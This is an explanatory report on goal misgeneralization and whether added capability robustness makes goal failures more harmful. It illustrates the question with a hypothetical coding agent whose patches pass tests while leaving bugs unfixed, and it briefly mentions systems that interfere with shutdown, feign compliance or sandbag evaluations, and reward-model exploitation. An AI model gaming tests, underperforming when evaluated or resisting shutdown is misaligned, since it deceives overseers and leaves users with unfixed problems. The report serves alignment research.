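# Whether improving capability robustness makes remaining goal failures more dangerous

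## The question and the two kinds of failure behind it

Machine-learning systems are trained in one set of situations and used in another. A program trained to read X-rays from one hospital's scanners, for example, may be given images from a different hospital's machines. Researchers call this difference a *distribution shift*, and they call a system *robust* if it still performs well after one. Making systems robust is a large branch of machine-learning research. Much of that work also counts as safety research, because it is reasonable to think that a system that fails less often does less harm.

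Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, think this idea leaves out a distinction. After a distribution shift, a system may stop acting competently, which is a *capability failure*. Or it may stay competent but pursue something other than the intended goal, which is a *goal failure*. Suppose a project removes capability failures but leaves goal failures unchanged. Then in some situations where the system used to achieve nothing coherent, it will now competently achieve the wrong thing. If that is worse than achieving nothing, the project has made the system more dangerous while improving its robustness.

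### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give an example of a goal failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn a numerical reward. The agent earned 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. It practised on 100,000 different levels, and in every one the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

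For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random place in the level. The agent kept its skill at getting past obstacles and enemies despite this shift, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

This happened because the coin was always at the far right in training. "Go to the coin" and "go right" called for the same moves and earned the same reward, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal. Going right was a *proxy*, something that coincides with the intended goal in training but can diverge from it elsewhere. The agent could also have learned to head for the end wall, so the researchers tested this by making the wall passable. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

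The reward was correct, which separates this case from the more familiar problem of designers rewarding the wrong thing. A system with a badly chosen reward does something unintended and scores well for it, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly on the reward it was trained on. A better reward would not have helped, but training on levels where the coin was not always at the right-hand end might have. The researchers tried this, and a later section covers the results.

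When an agent's capabilities fail in CoinRun, it dies or gets stuck, and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in their conference talk slides with an agent whose view of the game they corrupted by changing the contrast.

The two failures are easy to tell apart by eye in a platform game, but the paper also gives a formal test. It compares two explanations of the path τ that a system takes through its environment. The agent explanation assumes that the system is pursuing some reward, and averages over all the rewards it might be pursuing. The device explanation assumes that the system follows a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action, with no goal behind it. A goal failure has occurred when the system earns little reward in the new environment and yet, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), meaning that the agent explanation accounts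 better for what it did. Langosco and colleagues tried the test on paths they had constructed in a small grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that went reliably to the goal's old location, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorised route. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so for now the test is more useful as a definition than as a way to detect goal failures.

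They also list two conditions that are necessary for a goal failure. First, a proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training and diverge from it later. Second, training must be varied enough to produce robust capabilities, because an agent without them tends to memorise sequences of actions that stop working as soon as anything changes. The second condition gives some basis for the argument that robustness can make things worse, because a system needs some robust competence before it can fail in this way.

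### Why a goal failure can be worse than a breakdown

CoinRun does not establish that goal failures do more damage than capability failures. An agent that dies in a pit gets no reward, and neither does one that runs to the end without the coin. If anything, the second agent does slightly better, since it will sometimes run into the coin on the way.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows why the difference matters, using a single agent that failed in both ways. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changed between episodes. During training, a partner program that knew the correct order visited the spheres, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they left the view alone and replaced the partner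 with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it, avoiding obstacles as well as before but collecting one penalty after another. The agent could observe its rewards, so it had evidence throughout that something was wrong.

Doing nothing or moving at random in that world usually earns 0 or 1, but following the anti-expert earned a heavily negative total. The comparison is a little loose, because the two failures came from different disturbances and how bad the outcome could get depended on a penalty the designers had built in. Competent pursuit of the wrong goal is worse than incompetence when the environment, like this one, contains something worse than failure that a competent system can reach. Langosco and colleagues make the general point that a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas incompetence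 carries only the risk of accidents.

Shah and colleagues add that a failure counts as a goal failure only if the system is capable of the intended task in the new situation. They call a system capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would take little training compared with learning the task from scratch. If the system could not have done what the designers wanted, its failure is one of capability, however purposeful it looks. They also say a system has a goal if its behaviour can be described as performing some task well, whether or not anything inside it represents that task.

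### Robustness as two quantities

The argument that frames this subject predates these experiments. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) described an idea that he and his co-authors had found useful while writing *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a report on trained systems that themselves search for ways to meet some objective. Training selects such a system for doing well on the designers' objective, so in familiar situations it should competently do what they want. In unfamiliar situations it might break, or it might competently achieve an objective of its own.

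Mikulik proposed dividing robustness, usually treated as a single measure of how far performance drops when the situation changes, into two quantities. *Capability robustness* is how well a system's competence holds up under a distribution shift, and *goal robustness* is how well its pursuit of the intended goal does. (He labeled the axes "capabilities" and "alignment".) Crossing the two gives four combinations, shown here for CoinRun with the coin moved.

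| | Competence survives the shift | Competence does not survive |
|---|---|---|
| **Pursuit of the intended goal survives** | The agent finds the coin wherever it is | The agent heads for the coin, and dies or gets stuck |
| **Pursuit of the intended goal does not survive** | The agent runs past the coin to the end of the level | The agent heads for the end of the level, and dies or gets stuck |

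An observer would have trouble telling the two cells on the right apart, because an agent that falls into the first pit gives little sign of where it was going. If a researcher then makes the agent better at getting past pits, it moves one column to the left, and its row starts to matter. An agent in the top row now succeeds, while one in the bottom row shows *misdirection*, meaning that it competently achieves the wrong thing.

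Mikulik concluded that robust capabilities are good only insofar as robust goals match them. He thought people might prefer some systems to be totally confused in a new situation rather than competently pursue the wrong objective. He expected competent pursuit of the wrong objective to be the more dangerous failure in general, and gave the example of a system capable enough to interfere with attempts to shut it down.

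The conclusion is a little too strong as a general rule. If a system with imperfect goal robustness kept to the intended goal in most new situations and lost it in a few, extra competence would do good wherever the goal held. Whether that good outweighs the harm elsewhere depends on how common each kind of situation is and how good or bad the outcomes are. The note does not attempt this calculation, which comes up again below. It does establish that a single number for robustness cannot settle the question, because the same rise in competence can help or hurt.

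Mikulik acknowledged that although one can measure the drop in performance after a shift, he knew of no obvious way to measure either of his two quantities. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, later defined them but gave no method of measurement. A system is robust if it performs well in new situations on the objective it was trained under. It is capability robust if it performs well there on its *behavioural* objective, the one it appears to be pursuing. It is robust in its objective if perfect pursuit of that apparent objective would be acceptable by the standard of the training objective. One reader replied that performance would probably rise smoothly with more computation, more data and larger models, with no clear divide between the two kinds of robustness, and preferred a less sharp distinction. CoinRun shows that a small agent with an artificially uniform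 training set can have one kind of robustness without the other. It leaves open how far the two diverge in large systems with varied training, and much of the dispute over the argument depends on that.

### Benign and malign failures

Langosco and colleagues credit Mikulik's note and the report it grew out of as perhaps the first to make the distinction explicit. Mikulik wrote that his two kinds of failure correspond to what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had called benign and malign failures.

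In 2018, Christiano distinguished two kinds of failure while asking how one might guarantee that a powerful system never fails catastrophically. In a *benign* failure, the system meets something new, does not know how to handle it and performs poorly. In a *malign* failure, the system still behaves competently but applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. He doubted that anyone could eliminate benign failures in the worst case, or needed to, and he thought malign failures were rarer and perhaps avoidable. He therefore wanted research to focus on malign failures, which he regarded as an existential risk even without another dangerous technology or situation.

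These failures are "benign" only in a relative sense. Christiano compared them to holes in physical or computer security, because the erratic behaviour may happen to serve an attacker. He also noted that when the stakes are high enough, plain incompetence can be disastrous, as it can be in people. So a system that controls something dangerous needs capability robustness for ordinary safety reasons.

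He also thought the line between the two kinds of failure was not always sharp. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches every available strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A slight error in the prediction is a capability failure in one component. But the search will exploit that error, which causes a goal failure in the whole system, because the system now works powerfully toward something the person did not want.

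### The maintenance agent

In a hypothetical case, a company has an AI agent that maintains software. It reads a bug report, edits the code, runs the tests and submits the change to a human reviewer. Its developers trained it with a correct reward, giving it credit only when engineers had independently confirmed that the bug was gone. But every training task came from well-kept projects where the tests passed if and only if the bug was fixed. "Fix the bug" and "make the tests pass" therefore earned the same credit on every task, as reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end did in CoinRun.

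Now the company assigns the agent to unfamiliar code, an old system in a little-used language, with tests that cover few of the cases that matter. Sometimes the result is a breakdown, in which the agent repeats a failed command or calls functions that do not exist, then submits code that does not run. The reviewer loses a few minutes and rejects the change.

At other times the agent handles the code competently but treats the proxy as its target. The test checks one input, so the agent adds a line that returns the expected answer for that input and leaves the bug in place for all others. It could have fixed the bug properly, so by the standard of Shah and colleagues this is a goal failure. The tests pass, the change looks tidy, and the reviewer approves it, so the company records the bug as fixed while its customers still have it. This is misdirection, and it is harder to notice than the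 patch that would not run.

A research team proposes to make the agent more robust by training it to recover from tool errors, such as a command that times out or a missing package, and to navigate code unlike any it has seen. They expect far fewer unusable submissions, and they are probably right. They describe the project as safety research and apply for safety funding.

Fewer unusable submissions could mean either of two things, which makes the application hard to judge. The floundering attempts may become real repairs, which would help customers. Or some of them may become convincing changes that pass the tests but repair nothing, and the reviewer would lose the signal that used to help catch bad work. Learning to recover from a timed-out command does not affect which of these will happen. The training on unfamiliar code might, if it included projects where the tests pass while the bug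 remains, but the team has not said that it will. Is their proposal safety work?

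## Telling which kind of failure a research project removes

To judge the maintenance team's proposal, a reviewer has to know which failures the new training would remove. The reviewer can sort failures by splitting Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization into two questions about a system that has done badly in a new setting.

By lightly tuning the system, either by rewording the prompt or training it briefly on a few examples, a reviewer can test whether it could have achieved the intended goal in the situation where it failed. To check for a goal failure, the reviewer can look at whether the untuned system was performing some other task well.

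A system has had a goal failure if it could have done the job with light tuning and its untuned behaviour amounts to some other task done well. If it could not have done the job even with light tuning, it has had a capability failure. Light tuning would fix some systems whose untuned behaviour doesn't amount to any task done well. These have broken down too, though they may be easy to repair. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, and they give no figure for how much tuning counts as light.

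### Three cases from Shah and colleagues

One of their examples involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression had two unknowns, so the computer always asked the user for two values before it answered. They then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns. It handled those with one or three. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" and gave the right answer once the user replied.

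Gopher could do the arithmetic, so the answer to the capability question is yes. The prompt even included an instruction to give the value when all the variables were known. The answer to the goal question is also yes, because Gopher's behaviour fits the goal of asking the user at least one question before answering. This is therefore a harmless goal failure.

An agent's behaviour can also fall between the intended goal and a wrong one. In a small grid world, an agent earned a point for each apple, lost one whenever a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around and shields were worth having. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters early on, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so it was not simply following the rule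 "always prefer shields". Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

In the third case, InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. This behaviour fits the goal of giving an informative answer to any question. However, the people who rated its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one. If they did, the feedback was at fault and the case is not a goal failure by this definition. Shah and colleagues leave the case unresolved.

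### The maintenance agent's failures

The maintenance agent's worst patch returned the expected answer for the one input that the test checked. To find out whether the agent was able to fix the bug properly, an engineer could give it the same bug again with a note that the repair must work for every input, or tune it on a few dozen correct repairs from the same code. If it then fixes the bug, it already had the ability.

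To tell which goal an agent has, researchers need tasks where "fix the bug" and "make the tests pass" call for different actions. In one such task, the tests already pass despite the bug, so an agent that aims to pass tests has nothing to do. In another, the test is wrong, and a correct repair makes it fail. If the agent chooses passing the tests over fixing the bug in nearly all such tasks, "make the tests pass" is a good description of its goal.

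That description might not be the only good one. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding agent whose goal is to have people click the "merge" button, which accepts a proposed change. In the maintenance agent's training, a fixed bug, a passing test and an approving reviewer always occurred together, so it too could have learned to seek approval. The engineer could tell these possible goals apart with tasks in which reviewers are willing to approve a change that fails its tests.

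For the patches that called non-existent functions, the engineer could add a manual for the little-used language and some worked examples to the prompt. If the agent still cannot write code that runs, that is a capability failure. Nothing about those patches suggests that the agent has another goal.

The same agent fails in both ways, so it makes more sense to sort failures than systems. A reviewer could ask the team to sort two samples of failed submissions, one from before the new training and one from after it. Training the agent to recover from timed-out commands should reduce breakdowns, and the later sample would show how many of those breakdowns had become convincing patches that repair nothing.

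### Any behaviour can be read as competent

The goal question has a weakness that more observation cannot fix. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how a machine might infer what people want from what they do, given that people often plan badly. They described a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in every state. So p(R) = π, and the observer sees only π.

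"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces π. So even someone who could predict a person's every action could not tell from that alone what the person wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. One pairs the planner that always produces π with a reward of zero for everything. Another pairs a greedy planner, which takes whichever action gives the most immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. A short program can turn any other explanation into either of these by running that explanation's planner on its reward to get π and then building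 the new pair from π, so no other explanation can be much simpler. They argue, less formally, that the true explanation is more complex because it has to include the person's particular biases. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity. The result assumes that simplicity is measured in a reasonable programming language, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what "reasonable" means.

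The argument also applies to AI agents. An agent that repeats a failed command forever is acting optimally under a reward function that favours repeating it, so its breakdown could count as a goal failure. The patch written for one input could come from a poor planner that was trying to fix the bug, which would make it a capability failure. Even an agent that reliably fixes bugs might want to keep them and always choose the worst means to that end. Nobody would believe this, but the agent's behaviour alone does not rule it out.

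Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They point out that people must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree in their judgements of one another.

### What experiments can settle

Readers raised the same difficulty in the comments on Mikulik's note. One asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. Another suggested an image classifier's mistake, and the first asked why that did not count as failing at the objective "classify pandas accurately". A third commenter gave the example of robots that plan by searching for actions with a high reward. These robots often do badly in new settings because the search is too hard for them, even though someone wrote the reward by hand and knows exactly what it is. The commenter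 admitted that one could always infer some strange reward from a robot's bad plans and call that its goal, but thought this was going too far.

When asked why anyone should distinguish two kinds of robustness if behaviour does not divide into planner and reward, the commenter replied that Armstrong and Mindermann had ruled out only the naive way of dividing it. People routinely have other information, and in practice they can often guess which kind of failure they are seeing, for example by trying fine-tuning or prompting.

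This reply is a good one, because tuning can reveal differences between agents that their behaviour does not. Two agents might write identical bad patches, but one might need five examples to start writing good ones while the other needs fifty thousand. The reply still assumes that a skill that appears after very little tuning was mostly there before, but that is much easier to accept than the claim that an agent repeating a failed command is getting what it wants.

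Another reader, William_S, proposed a way to measure competence that relies less on human judgement. The method infers a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new setting, then counts the training steps a fresh system needs to earn as much of that reward as the original did. A larger count would mean that more competence had survived the shift. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone does not determine the reward function. If the inferred reward is for copying the original system, an elaborate but pointless routine could take many steps to reproduce and would look highly competent. The count is therefore meaningful only with an assumption about the system's rationality.

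The capability question has a more developed experimental form. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models use the abilities they have. They defined goal-directedness as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated an agent that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks it thought tallest, to estimate how tall the towers would be if the model fully used its ability. If random choices gave towers of 15 cm on average, full use of the model's ability gave 16.8 cm, and the model managed 15.9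 cm, its score would be 0.5.

A model that estimates heights poorly can score 1 on this measure while building mediocre towers, which would be a shortfall of capability alone. Most of the eight models the researchers tested scored below 1. Often the model could estimate a height well when that was its whole task, but took too few measurements when estimating was one step in a larger task. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025 with at most five blocks. Their method needs tasks that split into separately testable parts, and real software maintenance may not split that way.

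A low score shows that a model had ability it did not use, but not whether it was making little effort or pursuing something else. A score below zero is more informative, because it means the model did worse than chance. The agent that followed the anti-expert from sphere to sphere would score below zero, since it earned less than random movement did.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their example, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, so every path is equally good for finding cheese and searching looks the same as wandering at random. They grant that measuring abilities separately, as Everitt and colleagues do, might deal with cases like this. The harder problem they raise is how finely to specify a goal, since a mouse that wants cheese and one that wants to stave off hunger may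 behave identically. They conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

A reviewer usually needs to separate only the goals that would lead to different outcomes in use, and does not need to identify the agent's one true goal. Langosco and colleagues could not tell "go right" from "go to the end wall" until they made the wall passable, but that one experiment was enough.

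Experiments of this kind are less reliable with systems that may behave differently when tested. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems grow more capable, because a system with other goals may find it useful to appear compliant. It also cites work on models that underperform during evaluation. Such a model could seem to lack an ability it has, leading researchers to mistake a goal failure for a capability failure.

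### Sorting techniques by what they make robust

A reviewer often has to judge a proposal before there are any failures to classify. The next best guide is which part of the system the technique changes.

| What the technique makes robust | Typical techniques | Failures it mainly removes | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and world knowledge | Training on varied or corrupted images; supplying documentation for an unfamiliar language | Capability failures | Does the new training material include cases where the proxy and the intended goal diverge? |
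| Planning and persistence | Practice at recovering from tool errors, backtracking and revising plans | Capability failures | What does the system pursue once it no longer gets stuck? |
| The reward model or learned objective | Adversarial training of the reward model; training on situations that separate the proxy from the goal | Goal failures | Does the system's aim change, or only its score on a benchmark? |
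| Knowing when to stop | Asking for help; declining a task; deferring to a person | Either kind, depending on what triggers the stop | Does the system stop when the goal is in doubt, or only when its skill is? |

Much of the practical literature on agents is about perception, knowledge and planning. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) sorts agents' failures by the abilities behind them, including tool use, knowledge, instruction-following, handling of long contexts and planning. It matches these failures with changes to the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools and context. A patch that competently achieves the wrong thing has no obvious place on this list, except perhaps under instruction-following. An engineer who fixed every failure on the list would have a more capable maintenance agent but would know little more about its goal.

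Research on getting agents to stop is harder to classify, because the kind of failure it removes depends on what triggers the stop. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several learned functions that all fit the training data and deferring to a person wherever they disagree. For the maintenance agent, this could mean keeping one version that aims to fix bugs and another that aims to pass tests. They would agree on well-kept projects but disagree on a bug whose test checks only one input. That bug would then go to an engineer, which would prevent a goal failure. But the system may defer too often if every version has to agree, and nobody can be sure that any version has the right goal. An agent that stops only when its commands keep failing would never stop at the one-input test, because its commands succeed there.

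*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, shows how capability failures and goal failures can get mixed in practice. It classifies more than 3,600 records of failed attempts by "capability dimension", but one of the failure modes it lists is an agent that redefines the goal from the outset. A count of capability failures based on those headings would include some that look like goal failures. A language model did the classifying, and its labels agreed closely between runs, but that does not show the categories are right.

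Some techniques belong in two rows. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training agents that set their own targets and plan towards them, so that they make fewer mistakes about which targets they can reach. The paper argues that this reduces capability failures, because judging a target depends on knowing how to reach it, and also goal failures, because the agent rejects more bad targets. The second benefit is limited because the agent would still accept a wrong target that is easy to reach, such as the right-hand end of a CoinRun level.

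### Why a reward model that is hard to fool changes the goal

Adversarial training means training a system on inputs designed to make it fail. It helps an image classifier stay accurate on unusual inputs, but when applied to a reward model, it can change the goals another system learns.

Suppose the company can no longer afford to have engineers confirm every repair. It trains a reward model to predict their verdicts from past ones, then trains the maintenance agent to earn high scores from that model. The agent tries many kinds of patch and keeps whatever scores well. If the reward model gives high marks to a tidy patch that handles only the tested input, the agent will learn to write such patches, and more training will make it better at writing them. Whatever the reward model wrongly scores highly becomes part of the agent's goal.

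Training the agent also causes a distribution shift for the reward model, because the agent starts to produce patches unlike any that the engineers judged. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reviews evidence that accuracy on familiar inputs guarantees little about accuracy on different ones, and that training a system against an imperfect reward model amplifies the reward model's errors. Christiano described this situation, in which a capability failure in one component becomes a goal failure in the whole system. Making the reward model more competent is therefore work on the agent's goal robustness. If the company adds matched pairs of real repairs and one-input patches to the reward model's training, the agent stops getting credit for the one-input patches.

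*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) lists the general argument among "dubious" arguments for research on adversarial robustness, under the heading "Proxies Need to be Robust to Optimization Pressure". According to this argument, future agents may be guided by neural networks that score their actions, and if those networks can be fooled, the agents will pursue something other than what people want. The paper places it opposite the argument that robustness is simply general capability. On that view, self-driving cars are not in wide use because they are not robust enough, so making them more robust makes them more capable.

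Both arguments can be right, because they concern different components. A car that copes with unusual roads has better perception, which belongs in the first row of the table, while a reward model that resists exploitation steers another system's goal. The counter-argument is still partly right, because a better reward model is also a better tool for producing capable systems. Ren and colleagues think that only measurement can settle such disputes. Their results, which a later section covers, show that adversarial-robustness benchmarks differ widely in how strongly they correlate with general capability.

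*HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one good answer and one written to exploit the scorer, and found severe failures on some kinds of exploit. Its remedy removes the part of a reward model's final scoring step that responds to features of exploitative answers. This made the models harder to exploit while preserving their general ability, which is some evidence that the gain did not come from an increase in general capability.

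*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also trained language models against the hardened reward models. These models drifted less from their starting point than models trained against ordinary reward models, and a language model acting as judge preferred their answers. This is consistent with less exploitation of the reward models. But a judge can prefer an answer because it is more competent or because it aims at the right thing, so the preference alone does not show which improved.

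### The word "robustness" on a proposal

The word "robust" does not show whether a project addresses goal failures or capability failures. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), it describes a policy chosen to do well even under the worst of the rewards that the available proxy might stand for, so the work is about goals. In a proposal to help an agent recover from timed-out commands, it describes persistence, which is a capability. Closer supervision is not a reliable sign of work on goals either. Process reward models score each step of a system's reasoning, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics. That evidence supports better checking of individual steps, but does not show that these models can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

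Projects that use almost the same method can remove different kinds of failure. Domain randomization, a common way to make agents robust, varies the training situations at random. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level. That variation corrected the goal because it changed the coin's position. Varying the scenery or the enemies while leaving the coin at the end would not have trained the agent to prefer the coin to the right-hand end.

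The number of training cases in which the proxy and the true goal diverge matters too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared domain randomization, which draws training levels at random, with methods that select levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own. An agent that pursues a proxy has high regret on levels where the proxy and the true goal diverge, so the regret-based methods usually select more of them. In one environment, such levels made up only 1% of the supply. Agents trained with domain randomization still learned the wrong goal there, while those trained with any of the regret-based methods did not. The maintenance team could therefore include a few badly tested projects in its training on unfamiliar code and still produce an agent whose goal is to pass the tests.

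## When added competence does more harm than good

A project that removes breakdowns but leaves some goal failures could still do good, depending on how often each outcome occurs and how much it matters.

### A better planner with the same biased scores

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use the example of a system that plans with two learned models to explain how competence could do harm. The transition model predicts how each action will change the state of the world, and the reward model scores the predicted states. PlaNet, an agent of this kind, generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead, adds up the scores, and refines its plan towards the sequences with the highest totals.

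A better transition model would probably reduce capability failures, because fewer plans would go wrong. But if the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions help the system pursue the wrong goal more competently. Ngo and colleagues conclude that measures which usually improve generalization may be ineffective or harmful where goal failures exist.

They make this argument without numbers, so the ones here are only an illustration. Suppose the planner has two plans. Plan A takes 1 step, gets a score of 1 from the reward model, and is worth 1 to the designers. Plan B takes 10 steps, gets a score of 5, and is worth −20. An unfinished plan scores 0 and is worth 0. The transition model predicts each step correctly with probability p, and a single wrong prediction leaves the plan unfinished. The planner uses the correct value of p, so its expected score is p for plan A and 5p¹⁰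 for plan B.

| Accuracy per step | Expected score of A | Expected score of B | Plan chosen | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.54 | A | 0.80 |
| 83% | 0.83 | 0.78 | A | 0.83 |
| 84% | 0.84 | 0.87 | B | −3.5 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.74 | B | −7.0 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 4.52 | B | −18.1 |

The planner switches to plan B when 5p¹⁰ = p, at an accuracy of about 84%. Below that accuracy, improving the transition model helps a little. Just above it, the expected true value drops from about 0.8 to below −3, and each further improvement lowers it more because the planner finishes plan B more often. A planner that did not account for its own accuracy would choose plan B from the start. At 80% accuracy it would usually fail to finish the plan, but its expected true value would still be about −2, and the harm would grow steadily with accuracy instead of jumping.

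Long plans gain most from accuracy, because the chance of error compounds with each step. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result, that an agent able to achieve long-horizon goals, even if it often fails, must have learned a highly accurate model of its environment. Improving a system's predictions therefore mostly adds long plans to what it can do. This is harmful if the reward model overrates some of those plans, which seems likely if it was trained mainly on short ones. If plan B were truly worth 20, the same improvement would be a large gain. The example shows that added accuracy can do harm, but not how often.

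Fixing the reward model halfway might not help either. With 99% accuracy, the planner returns to plan A only if plan B's score falls below about 1.09, so cutting the score from 5 to 2.5 would not change its choice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small reward error is enough to cause failure. An agent can reach a valuable final goal by passing through an intermediate state, but after reaching the goal it spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state one-twentieth of the reward for the final goal. The policy with the highest average proxy reward stays at the intermediate state and never reaches the goal.

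### Optimizing an incomplete objective

The planner's switch depends on numbers chosen to produce it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about systems that keep optimizing a proxy that leaves something out.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes that a person cares about. More of any attribute is better, but a shared resource limit forces trade-offs between them, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

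They first prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were not, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, and score higher. This may not be bad overall, since the gains in the counted attributes could outweigh the losses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which the losses outweigh the gains. For every level of utility u, the set of states that are within the resource limit and at least as good as u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any one direction must either exceed the resource limit or make the world worse than u. They prove that if this condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy that is continuous and rises with every attribute it counts eventually pushes utility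 down to u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. They also prove that if the condition fails for some u, there is such a proxy that a robot can maximize while utility keeps returning to at least u.

When the condition holds, diminishing returns are usually the reason. It holds if the benefit of putting another unit of resources into an attribute falls towards zero as the attribute grows, utility and resource use are both sums of separate contributions from each attribute, and raising an attribute always uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources per unit.

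Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. If its designers count only revenue and engagement, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

The amount of optimization has the same role here as predictive accuracy did for the planner. The robot leaves people better off if it stops early but worse off if it continues. A person wrote the robot's proxy objective, unlike the CoinRun agent's, but the theorem does not depend on that difference because it concerns only what happens once a system is optimizing a proxy.

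NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), but its meta-review reported concerns about whether the results apply to real settings and how transparent the conditions are. Neth objects more specifically in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem predicts a loss only if the floors are low enough, and gives an example where they are not. Two features, x and y, share a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither can fall below 0, and true utility is x + y. Optimizing a proxy that counts only x leads to about x = 4.25 and y = 0, where true utility is 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), where utility was 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), where utility was 4.

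Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out any utility function with a lower limit, even though optimizing a proxy can clearly do harm when utility has such a limit. He proposes another condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some feature the proxy omits is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. When this holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now.

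His condition is easier to check against a real case. For the maintenance agent, an omitted feature could be how well the code handles inputs that no test covers. The old system presumably handles many of these inputs correctly. If it handled none correctly, it would probably be worse than it is now, even if it passed every test.

Neth acknowledges that these are long-run results, and that predicting how soon a proxy fails would require stronger assumptions about how the optimization proceeds. A reviewer therefore cannot use the theorem to determine whether a particular gain in competence would take the maintenance agent past the turning point.

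### An expected-loss formula

A reviewer judging one project needs a calculation with quantities that can be estimated. The model below is original to this report and deliberately simple.

Suppose a system attempts a task after a distribution shift. With probability c it stays competent, and otherwise it breaks down. If it stays competent, it pursues the wrong goal with probability m, the goal-failure rate. A breakdown causes a loss of B, misdirection causes a loss of M, and a success brings a gain of V. All three measure the difference from not using the system at all. The expected loss per attempt is

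L = (1 − c)B + c[mM − (1 − m)V].

A negative L means that the system does more good than harm. Raising c replaces some breakdowns with competent attempts, so it trades a certain loss of B for an average loss of mM − (1 − m)V. Added competence therefore increases expected loss when

mM > B + (1 − m)V.

Solving for m gives the *break-even goal-failure rate*, the rate above which more competence makes things worse:

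m* = (B + V) / (M + V).

For the maintenance agent, let B = 1 for the few minutes a reviewer spends rejecting a broken patch, V = 2 for a real repair, and M = 50 for a bug that customers still have but the company believes it has fixed. Then m* is 3/52, or about 5.8%.

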